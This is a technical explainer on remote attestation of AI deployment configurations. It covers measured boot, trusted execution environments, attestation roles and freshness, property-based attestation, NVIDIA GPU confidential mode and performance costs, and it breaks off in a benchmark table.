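# Remote attestation of AI deployment configurations with trusted hardware

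## How remote attestation works and who takes part

In remote attestation, a machine gives an outside party signed evidence of the software it has started. Hardware in the machine records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs, then signs the record with a key that even the machine's owner should be unable to extract. The outside party needs no access to the machine to check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of software it has approved. For an AI service, the software is the deployment configuration, meaning the weights, inference code, instructions, settings and permissions with which the operator runs the model.

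Suppose a service summarises one document per request. Its operator, the party that runs the service and often controls the hardware, tells customers that the weights never change, that the service keeps no memory between requests, and that the model has no tools or outbound network access. A customer who sends in a contract can't check any of these claims from the summary they get back. The summary would look the same if the operator had kept a copy of the contract, and might look much the same if a cheaper model had written it.

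Signed logs are weak evidence of how an AI service is configured. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that the operator's own software writes every field of such a log, so a service with a swapped model or a disabled safety filter can still produce a well-formed, correctly signed record. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also covers a looser sense of "attestation", in which companies document a model's approved uses for annual reviews and regulatory reports. Those documents also rest on the operator's word. Remote attestation draws its evidence from below the software that the operator controls.

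Remote attestation uses standard cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and certificate chains. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from data of any size, and it is infeasible to find different data with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate chain is a series of signed statements about public keys. It starts with a key the checker already accepts, here usually the chip manufacturer's, and ends with the key inside a particular chip.

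The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind much of this hardware, adds in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that whoever checks the evidence must have something to grant or withhold. If failed checks are only recorded in a file that nobody reads, attestation has no effect on security.

### Measured boot

Measured boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. On an ordinary PC or server the hashes go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's measurement registers. It can only "extend" them, by a rule that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, gives in this form:

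new = H(old || H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and || means writing two values end to end. In a simple chain the procedure runs as follows.

1. At power-on the register holds a known starting value, say zero, and the processor begins in a small piece of firmware, the root of trust for measurement. No earlier stage measures it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) describes it as "implicitly trusted".
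2. This firmware hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), extends the register with the hash, writes an entry in an event log, and only then starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel can do the same for the application, which here is the summarising program.
5. On request, the TPM signs the register's value. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, call the signed report a quote.

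A small example shows why the final value depends on every component and on their order. Suppose the hashes of the bootloader, kernel and summarising program are 41, 08 and 75. In place of a real hash function, each step writes the old register value and the new number side by side and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, so the first step gives 0041, which leaves 41. The second gives 4108, which leaves 34, and the third gives 3475, which leaves the final value, 80.

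| Chain | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader 41, kernel 08, program 75 | 41 | 34 | 80 |
| Same chain with an altered kernel, 09 | 41 | 35 | 83 |
| Kernel first, then bootloader, then program | 08 | 65 | 76 |

The toy function has a flaw that a real one must not have. An operator with the altered kernel could look for a last component whose hash is 72, because 3572 again leaves 80, the approved value. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to return a register to the approved value after a wrong component has gone in.

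This also defeats a doctored bootloader that reports a clean kernel. The firmware adds the bootloader's hash to the register before the bootloader runs, and no later extension removes it, so the bootloader can falsify the measurements of what loads after it but not its own. Only the root of trust can misreport itself, because nothing beneath it measures it.

An operator who could reset the register could also evade the check by feeding in the approved hashes from scratch. The Trusted Computing Group's specification therefore forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the host machine, which makes the processor start again from the root of trust.

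A final value of 83 shows that something differs from the approved chain but not what. As the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains, register contents are hard to interpret, and the log exists for that reason. The checker repeats the extensions listed in the log and compares the outcome with the signed register. 3mdeb

The TrenchBoot blog series (2020) includes a short script function that performs the extend calculation in ordinary software, so the check needs no special equipment. The log needs no protection, because a falsified log will not reproduce the signed value.

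Remote attestation requires the same software to give the same value on every start, so TianoCore keeps the system clock, fan speed, boot count and serial numbers out of the registers.

### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot records what started, but by itself it does not stop an administrator from reading the machine's memory or patching the program later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the running code. In the paper's comparison, a typical TPM provides the first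 two protections only for cryptographic keys. Sardar and Fetzer (2023) object that the comparison specifies no threat model, which is a fair complaint about any ranking of the two by safety. They still differ in scope, because the summarising program can run inside a TEE but not inside a TPM.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how a TEE starts. The host, which need not be trusted, copies the software image into memory and hands it over to the hardware, which hashes the contents. After the handover, memory encryption keeps the host from reading the TEE's memory. Later attestation reports contain the hash, details of the processor and its firmware version, and a signature that chains to the processor vendor.

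The host can add memory pages after start-up, and their contents do not appear in the report. The code in the initial, measured pages must therefore check or measure whatever it loads next, which amounts to repeating measured boot inside the TEE.

TEEs for remote use are either enclaves or confidential virtual machines. (ANSSI calls both "enclaves".) An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects part of one program, while the rest stays outside and handles input and output. The protected part can be small enough to review properly, but developers have to split their software to fit, and many avoid this work by loading a compatibility layer that makes the enclave large again. A confidential virtual machine, as in AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX or Arm's CCA, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs unmodified, but there is far more code to measure.

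A confidential virtual machine seems better suited to running a language model than an enclave, because ANSSI lists support for memory-intensive workloads and graphics processors among the weaknesses of enclaves. In October 2025, the agency also found that no cloud provider let customers audit the full start-up chain of a confidential virtual machine, though customers could build one on hardware they control.

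These parts were developed over about two decades. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene* dates Arm's TrustZone, the TEE found in most smartphones, to 2004. By June 2006 the Trusted Computing Group had a specification for recording the start-up of EFI firmware in a TPM, and a mobile-industry standard formalised the TEE that same year. TrustZone isolates code but, as ANSSI notes, does not provide the measurement and remote attestation that secure remote execution needs. Intel's SGX, available from 2015, provides both. AMD's SEV then introduced protection for whole virtual machines, and Intel and Arm followed with TDX and CCA. Most recently, protection has been extended to accelerators. The Trusted Computing Group describes new accelerators whose encrypted link ends inside the confidential virtual machine, and Sokolov mentions graphics processors that attest to their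 own state.

### Roles and message flows

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define the roles and the messages that pass between them. The document is informational and prescribes no protocol, so a vendor's claim to follow it says little about security. Applied to the summarising service, the roles might fall out like this:

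| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, the signed report of measurements | The confidential virtual machine and the processor under it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware, usually by certificate | The processor manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | An auditor who built the approved software, or the operator |
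| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | An audit firm, or a program on the customer's computer |
| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for that appraisal | The audit firm's management, or the customer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer with the contract, or a regulator |
| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for accepting results | The customer's security department |

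Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles, so anyone judging a scheme should check who holds each one. If the operator supplies the reference values, runs the verifier and announces the result, the customer still has to take the operator's word. A customer who accepts only the reference values from the operator can learn that the machine runs what the operator published, but someone else then has to examine what was published.

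The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back a result, which it can store and show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it unread to a verifier and receives the result directly.

The passport model takes less work for a service with thousands of customers, because one appraisal serves them all. Customers then depend on a result that may be hours old and on a verifier that the operator chose, although each customer still decides whose signature to accept. A regulator would more likely want the background-check model, where it can choose its own verifier. The verifier can be a program on the relying party's own machine, so no outside verifier is needed. However, the evidence can contain sensitive details about the operator's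 machine, and the relying party may see them in this model.

### Nonces and fresh evidence

A valid signature does not show when the hardware made it. The operator could start the approved summariser on Monday, save the signed report, install a different model on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's report. The standard defence is a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for one exchange. In the sequence given by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the verifier sends the nonce as a challenge, the attester passes it to the trusted hardware, and the hardware signs it together with the measurements. If the operator presents Monday's report on Tuesday, the verifier can reject it because it does not contain the new nonce.

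Sokolov tested this on a small scale with a software emulation of a TPM. The verifier accepted a fresh report from the approved state, flagged a mismatch when the report contained a different value for the model's measurement, and rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce. The test shows that the logic works, but not how secure real hardware is. The "model" was also a placeholder value rather than a hashed file of weights.

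Signed timestamps can replace nonces as a way to show that evidence is recent if the attester has a trustworthy clock, but Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs lack one. A third party can also distribute identifiers that change periodically, so that verifiers don't have to track a separate nonce for every exchange.

None of these methods shows when the measurements were taken. A nonce proves that the hardware signed after the challenge, but the signed values may have been recorded at a start-up weeks earlier, and the machine's state can change just after the signature. A nonce also does not show that the customer's document goes to the machine that answered, since an operator could forward the challenge to a correctly configured machine and process documents on another. Attested TLS addresses this forwarding problem by tying the key of an encrypted connection to the evidence.

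### Keeping data secret and proving which code runs

Vendors mostly sell this hardware to keep data secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use. A typical buyer might be a hospital that rents a server and does not want the cloud provider to read patient records. The hospital chooses the software itself and uses attestation to confirm that it arrived intact before releasing the key to the records.

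With the summarising service, the customer or regulator is instead suspicious of the operator, and wants to know what software the operator chose. Keeping data secret from the cloud provider does not establish this. A confidential virtual machine can keep a copy of every contract it receives in memory that the cloud provider cannot read, and its secrecy feature will still have worked as promised. An operator whose model weights are public and whose documents are not sensitive may have no need for secrecy and still need to prove which code runs.

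The two uses depend on each other. ANSSI points out that data stays secret only if the code is the expected code, because a tampered program could send the data out. Proof of the code, in turn, depends on keeping the hardware's signing key secret, because anyone who extracts that key can sign evidence for software that never ran. ANSSI cites past hardware attacks that exposed such keys, and it considers the technology too weak to stop targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. That warning matters more here than in the hospital's case, because the operator under scrutiny may own the machine.

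Even flawless evidence can show only which software and settings were used, not whether they work as intended. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. It distinguishes proof that the declared model and scoring rules handled an application from proof that the score was fair. The Trusted Computing Group similarly notes that a hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit of the software. If the summariser's measurement matches its reference value, the approved program started, but someone has to read its code to check that it keeps no memory between requests.

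## Stating the limits the service claims

An operational bound is a limit on what a service can do or keep, such as having no tools or no memory between requests. Before a verifier can check a service's bounds, the operator has to say which limits it means, precisely enough that someone could identify what would differ if the claim were false. A verifier can't check a general claim that the service is "bounded", because no reference value corresponds to that word.

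Breaking a broad promise into specific properties can also expose unstated conditions. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe CORDE, a system that lets an AI service send a user's data out of a confidential virtual machine only after recording the contents, recipient and reason in a log the user can inspect. The promise to the user is that the log conceals no disclosure. To make this checkable, they needed seven properties, three for the service that runs the model and four for the service that keeps the log. Two of them deal with an operator who runs two logs, writes disclosures to one and shows the user the other. Both logs would run approved software and pass attestation, so the user also has to check that the model's service writes to the log the user reads.

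### Seven claims for the summarising service

For the service that summarises one document per request, the operator's claims might read as follows.

1. The model's weights are the file with the published hash.
2. The inference code, which loads the weights and generates the text, is the published build.
3. The model receives the same published instructions with every document.
4. Once the service has returned a summary, it keeps nothing derived from the document, whether in memory, on disk or in logs.
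5. The program returns the model's output as text and never passes it to another program as a command.
6. The machine opens no network connections of its own and only answers those that customers open.
7. A summary never exceeds 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The claim about memory is wordy because it has to rule out shared caches. Model servers can cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. Shiina and colleagues separated this cache by user because reusing it across users can leak information. An operator with a shared cache might say in good faith that its service has no memory, since the model can't recall earlier documents, but the claim as worded above would be false for that service.

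A verifier can verify a claim about measured bytes by matching their hash. To verify a claim about what those bytes do when they run, someone must also work out their behavior from the code. Neither the hash nor the code is enough to verify a claim about things outside the machine.

| Claim | What it is about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| These weights | Measured bytes | A matching hash of the weights file |
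| This inference code | Measured bytes | A matching hash of the program |
| These instructions | Measured bytes | A matching hash of the text |
| No state kept between requests | What the bytes do | A review of everything the program can write to memory, disk or logs |
| No tools | What the bytes do | A review of where the model's output goes |
| No outbound network access | What the bytes do, if the machine's own software blocks connections; outside the machine, if a separate firewall does | A review of the network set-up, or an inspection of the firewall |
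| Maximum output length | What the bytes do | A review of the code that stops generation, and a matching hash of the setting |
| Documents go only to this machine (implied) | Outside the machine | Evidence about the route a document takes |
| It never gives harmful advice | The model's behaviour on every possible document | No measurement |

The operator did not write down the claim about where documents go, but the other claims are of little use to a customer if a second computer copies the contract on its way to the service. Evidence from one machine also cannot rule out copies of the model running elsewhere.

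Weights, code and instructions need separate rows because a match on one doesn't show that the others match. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) likewise distinguishes between a model, a configured deployment with its instructions and tools, and a running process, and warns that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions.

The limits on storage and networking have to come from the software. As Shiina and colleagues point out, a confidential virtual machine does not itself restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk.

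*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes proof of execution, a stronger kind of evidence for small devices. The trusted hardware attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. This could show that the approved program produced a customer's summary from their contract. By itself, it would not show whether the program kept a copy, because saving a copy changes neither the input nor the output.

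Like the length limit, the claim "It never gives harmful advice" covers every summary the service will ever produce. The length limit is provable because a few lines of code can count tokens and stop, whatever the model generates, but no comparable code exists for harm. Otsuka and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to randomness: the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave.

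Randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem. Shiina and colleagues turned off random token selection and kept other requests in the same batch from affecting the results. Two versions of their system then gave matching final responses on all 723 benchmark tasks. A summariser set up this way would still receive untested documents, and people would still disagree about which advice is harmful. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes producing test results with trusted hardware, but those results are evidence about the documents in the test. The operator could instead claim that a named filter program examines every summary. A reviewer can confirm that from the code, although the filter may miss things.

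### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Haldar, Chandra and Franz described this gap between hashes and behaviour in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), long before anyone ran language models in trusted hardware. They objected that a relying party wants to know whether a program obeys some policy, while attestation certifies only which executable is running. The relying party has to trust the vendor for the rest. Updates add to the problem because the verifier needs a reference value for every version of the program. If users can install any subset of 20 independent patches, there are 2^20 possible versions, just over a million.

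Their solution was to run the application on a trusted virtual machine, meaning a language runtime like Java's, not the whole-computer virtual machines of confidential computing. The verifier checks the runtime and its standard libraries by hash in the usual way. The runtime then checks or enforces properties of whatever program it runs and reports the outcome.

In one prototype for a file-sharing network, the verifier sent the runtime a small program that inspected outgoing messages, for instance to confirm that an offered file existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the monitor. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so the prototype showed that the checking worked but not that the reports were secure.

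A runtime of this kind could block every connection the summariser tries to open, so "no outbound network access" would hold for any version of the summariser. Someone would still have to read the runtime's code, but it should change less often than the programs that run on it.

Haldar and colleagues also suggested information-flow analysis, which traces where a program's data can end up, as a way to show that a program leaks nothing. CORDE applies this idea to code written in Rust. In under eight minutes, its checker started from 184 lines of an AI agent's code, followed calls through 41,622 statements of the compiler's intermediate code, and found no violations. The checker does not cover vLLM, the server that runs the model, which Shiina and colleagues trust not to communicate with the outside. This is a large exception because most of the summariser's work would happen in vLLM.

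Property-based attestation gives the analysis to an outside party. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also from 2004, worried that content providers would accept only a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. They wanted a machine to attest a property, meaning an aspect of its behaviour with respect to some requirement, without revealing its configuration. Ideally the trusted hardware would work out the properties itself, but they considered this "difficult, if not impossible". In their practical version, a trusted third party examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S has property P. The verifier accepts P if three conditions hold:

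- the hardware's signature on the measured configuration S′ is valid and covers a fresh nonce;
- the third party's signature on the pair (S, P) is valid;
- S = S′.

The machine can also prove that these conditions hold without disclosing S. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

For the summariser, P might be "opens no outbound connections", with an audit firm as the third party. The scheme still compares hashes (S = S′), but the firm is now accountable for the claim that S has property P. Every patch changes S and requires a new certificate, and if someone finds a bug that breaks P, the firm has to revoke the certificate for the affected version. Sadeghi and Stüble consider short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying way to handle revocation.

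The choice of third party matters more than the cryptography. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004), a parallel proposal from IBM, allows for a verifier that trusts a software distributor to say which files belong to which product, but not to certify the product's security. The same division would suit the summariser. Its operator can say which measurement belongs to release 3, but someone who has read the source code and has no stake in the answer should say whether release 3 keeps any state. Shiina and colleagues leave that judgement to users' own code review or to a trusted auditor. Few people who want a contract summarised will read the code, so most will depend on an auditor.

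*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends property attestation to large generative models, again with a trusted authority that supplies the reference values. Its properties relate an operation to its inputs and outputs, such as a chat session to the model that answered. The overhead was under 11% for common operations on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Such properties could support the claim about weights. The claim that the service "keeps nothing afterwards" fits this form less well, because it concerns what the operation leaves behind.

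### The adversary, the verifier and what stays private

How convincing a piece of evidence is can depend entirely on the adversary, so the operator and its customers need to agree on who might be cheating before they debate the evidence.

An outsider might hijack an honest operator's service, perhaps with instructions hidden in a document. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) addresses this case for AI agents on scientific computing clusters. Its system monitors an agent's requests to the operating system and compares them with declared limits on data, network connections and tools. This can help an honest operator keep its promises, but it can't prove to a customer that the operator does so, because the design assumes that the defender controls the cluster and that the attacker starts without administrator rights. The summariser's operator has those rights and could falsify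 the monitor's reports.

Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect against a dishonest cloud host. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, as hostile. The design still trusts AMD, whoever has physical possession of the machine, and the code inside the virtual machine. In a typical cloud, one company both runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, so customers must still trust that company with physical access to the machine.

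The hospital that runs its own software on a rented server can perhaps accept this limit, because a large cloud provider has little reason to attach probes to its own machines. But if the adversary is the service's operator, it chose the code. If it also owns the machine, it has physical possession too, and AMD is the only party trusted in AMD's design that is not the adversary.

Code review also gets harder. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware will correctly report the measurement of an image with a backdoor, but give no sign that the backdoor is there. While a reviewer of the hospital's software looks mainly for mistakes, the summariser's reviewer has to look for code the operator may have hidden, such as a routine that saves a contract only when it names a certain company.

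Even designs that treat the operator as the adversary assume limits on what it will do. Shiina and colleagues assume that it avoids any cheating users could detect, because it would lose their trust if discovered. Chantasantitam and colleagues give the adversary control of the host machine but exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design, so far only schematic, that does not rely on the operator's processors. The verifier would record hashes of all traffic on the data centre's link to the outside world, and the operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

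How much the operator must publish depends on who the verifier is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer could prove properties of its workload to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights, but says this still needs research and development on AI accelerators. A regulator may be able to read unpublished code under a duty of confidentiality. A customer's software can only compare hashes and check signatures, so it needs published reference values or a certificate from someone the customer trusts.

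Keeping an input secret can also leave it out of the evidence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a public program f that takes a public input x and an optional secret input s, and returns r = f(x, s). The hardware signs a measurement of f together with Hash(x, r), and s appears in neither. If the operator supplied the summariser's weights as s, it could replace them without changing the measurement of f, unless f checked their hash. The operator can prove that secret weights are fixed only if the evidence covers a hash of them.

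The summarising service is an example of the harder case, where the operator is the adversary. An audit firm reads the code and certifies the limits on storage, tools, networking and length, and each customer's software checks the evidence. The code and instructions are public, but the weights and the customers' documents are private.

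## Measuring the processor, the graphics processor and the boot sequence

The summariser's evidence must come from two kinds of chip. The processor runs the confidential virtual machine, including the inference code and the instructions. The graphics processor (GPU) does nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Each chip signs its own report, and a match on one report shows little about the other chip.

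### Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves

A TEE's launch measurement is the hash of its initial memory contents. The processor's report also has a field for data from the software that requests the report, such as a nonce or a hash of a connection key. Some platforms add registers that software can extend later, by the same rule as in measured boot.

MRTD is the launch measurement in Intel TDX. The TDX module, a layer of Intel firmware, records the virtual machine's initial contents and configuration there, according to a patch that an Intel engineer posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (2022). The Linux kernel documentation (2025) also lists four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which the guest can extend but not overwrite. Phala, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, says that RTMR0 records the virtual hardware and RTMR1 records the Linux kernel.

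A verifier that checks only MRTD can miss a replaced inference program. MRTD usually covers little more than the virtual machine's firmware, so two machines with the same firmware but different summarising programs can have the same MRTD.

The caller's field in TDX is REPORTDATA. enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains that a TDX report initially has only a checksum for use on the same machine. TDX then uses SGX's attestation mechanism to turn the report into a signed quote for outsiders. The quote also identifies the TDX module and its signer, as defined in IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), so a verifier can check the layer that took the launch measurement.

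In AMD's SEV-SNP, the attestation report holds the launch measurement in its MEASUREMENT field and the caller's data in REPORT_DATA. A security processor on the chip normally signs the report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware version. SEV-SNP has no run-time measurement registers of its own, so the initial image has to check the later boot stages itself or include a virtual TPM to record them.

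Nitro Enclaves run only in Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, and AWS's own hypervisor signs the evidence. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements. PCR0 covers the enclave's image file, PCR1 the kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the application. The other three identify the rented machine that launched the enclave, that machine's access role, and the image's signing certificate. An enclave in debug mode reports zeros in every register, so it fails any comparison with real reference values.

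| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 |
| Registers extended later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None, unless the image includes a virtual TPM | Additional PCRs, which the enclave can extend and then lock |
| Caller's data | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | `public_key`, `user_data`, `nonce` |
| Signer | An Intel enclave on the same machine | The chip's security processor | The Nitro Hypervisor |

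An operator that rents from AWS never physically possesses the machine, but customers depend on AWS for the hardware, the hypervisor and the signature. An enclave also has no GPU, so it suits only small models.

AWS also offers attestation for a whole rented machine. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 are always constant in this attestation so that AWS can safely update the earliest start-up code. Customers therefore can't detect changes to that code and have to trust AWS with it.

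### Why a processor report is not enough

A TEE on the processor protects the processor's own memory. To run a model, a GPU needs the weights and the document unencrypted in its memory, and both reach the GPU over a link called PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) treats that link as open to snooping and tampering.

The summariser's operator could attach a device that imitates a GPU. The approved program would then send it the approved weights and the customer's contract. The device could save the contract and return a summary from a cheaper model. The virtual machine's software would be unchanged, so the processor report would still match its reference values.

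A small model can run on the processor alone, which avoids this problem. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) runs Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside TDX and SGX, and argues that this can be cheaper or more secure than using a confidential GPU. For larger models and heavier traffic, the evidence will usually have to include the GPU.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

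NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives roughly this sequence.

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
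2. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and runs only signed firmware. Its firewalls then block the host, and any neighbouring GPUs, from a protected region of its memory, as NVIDIA engineers describe in ACM Queue.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU perform a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides end up with a secret key that someone recording the link can't compute.
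4. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the GPU and has it checked. Programs can use the GPU only after the check succeeds.
5. From then on, each side encrypts what it sends and places it in a "bounce buffer", a piece of shared memory from which the other side copies and decrypts it. The encryption also exposes altered messages, and a counter exposes replayed ones.
6. At shutdown, the system clears the GPU's state and destroys the keys.

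The report's signature depends on a unique key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one security engine on the GPU can read this key, and that the engine signs reports with a second key derived from identities built into the silicon.

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the H100's design by intercepting traffic between the chip and its drivers, because most of the firmware is closed. NVIDIA said in a 2023 talk that one engine produces the report, but named a different engine in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy unimportant for security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary, but it suggests that outsiders take much of the design on trust.

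### What the device report covers

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the GPU's measurements with a reference integrity manifest, a signed file of the values to expect from a given release. The documentation for Intel's attestation service, Intel (2026), includes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs. Its entries for each device fall into these groups:

| Subject | Entries in the sample |
|---|---|
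| Device identity | Model GB100 and a unique device number |
| Firmware | Version 97.00.D9.00.35, which matches a signed manifest |
| Driver | Version 590.48.01, which matches a signed manifest |
| Mode | Debugging disabled, secure boot on |
| Freshness | The nonce matches |
| Signing key | Valid certificates, none revoked |

None of the entries describes the weights or anything else in the GPU's memory. The result contains a SHA-256 digest for each GPU. In this format, the digest covers the device's own list of entries, but an auditor could mistake it for a hash of the model.

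The GPU's start-up report also usually can't include a hash of the model's weights, because the weights have not reached the GPU when it signs the report. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a process that allows programs onto the GPU only after attestation has succeeded, and NVIDIA describes sending model decryption keys to the virtual machine only then. NVIDIA's manifest could not contain a value for the weights either, because it covers NVIDIA's releases and not the summariser's model.

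The GPU would report the same measurements if the operator swapped in a cheaper model. To prove which weights are in use, software in the virtual machine has to hash the weight file before loading it.

NVIDIA certifies the device, supplies the reference values and usually runs the verifier. Intel's local verifier is an alternative, but it still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. A match with the reference values therefore shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

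NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that this set-up does not address, including a malicious virtual machine image from the model's provider and an application that logs what users send. Both matter for the summariser because its operator chose the code.

### Composite attestation

Composite attestation combines evidence from the processor and the GPU in one result. In Intel's version, a client program collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, then sends them to Intel's service. The service checks the quote itself, normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, and returns one signed token with a section for each kind of chip. Intel also supports GPU-only attestation but warns that it is incomplete because a GPU by itself is not a full TEE.

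A GPU report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered a challenge, but not which virtual machine is using the GPU or what software is sending it work. The operator could obtain a valid report from a GPU in another rack and process contracts on different hardware.

The confidential virtual machine closes this gap because it holds one end of the encrypted session. If its measured software requests the report from the GPU at the other end and stops when the check fails, the processor's evidence indirectly covers the GPU. An auditor has to read that software to confirm that it makes the check. Two valid reports in one token don't prove that it does, especially as Intel's documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server.

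This arrangement also makes the GPU's protection depend on the processor's. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore undermine the GPU's protection, even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

Vendors often make the release of a key depend on composite attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker that gives the virtual machine the key to an encrypted model only after checking the evidence. This does little for the summariser's customers, because the operator controls the model and can decrypt it anywhere.

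### Serving a model on several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, the model in NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark, has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 397 GB at one byte each. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, and a B200 has about 183 GB that programs can use.

On Hopper, ordinary confidential mode allows one GPU per virtual machine. Protected PCIe instead gives a single virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four connecting switches in an NVIDIA HGX server, and doesn't support smaller groups. It encrypts traffic to the processor but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve performance and extended attestation to the switches. An operator that owns the server could in principle tap the unencrypted links, though this might be hard in practice.

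Blackwell also encrypts NVLink. In 2026 NVIDIA said that HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns one overall pass or fail. A pass covers only the GPUs in the request, so a verifier should also compare the number of attested GPUs with the number the AI deployment uses.

NVIDIA has announced that its next generation will protect a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The network becomes an obstacle beyond a single server or rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card on the B200 system it tested. Data has to pass through the processors' encrypted buffers instead,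 which makes it harder to spread a model over several machines.

### The performance cost of confidential mode

Published measurements of the slowdown range from none to a loss of more than a third of a service's throughput. The earliest figures here come from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and are now mostly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests done for Mozilla on a rented Google Cloud machine. In the table, "in" and "out" are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per request.

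| Source | GPU and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100, Llama 3.1 8B | One request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100, Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits | One request at a time | None measurable |
| Chrapek | H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
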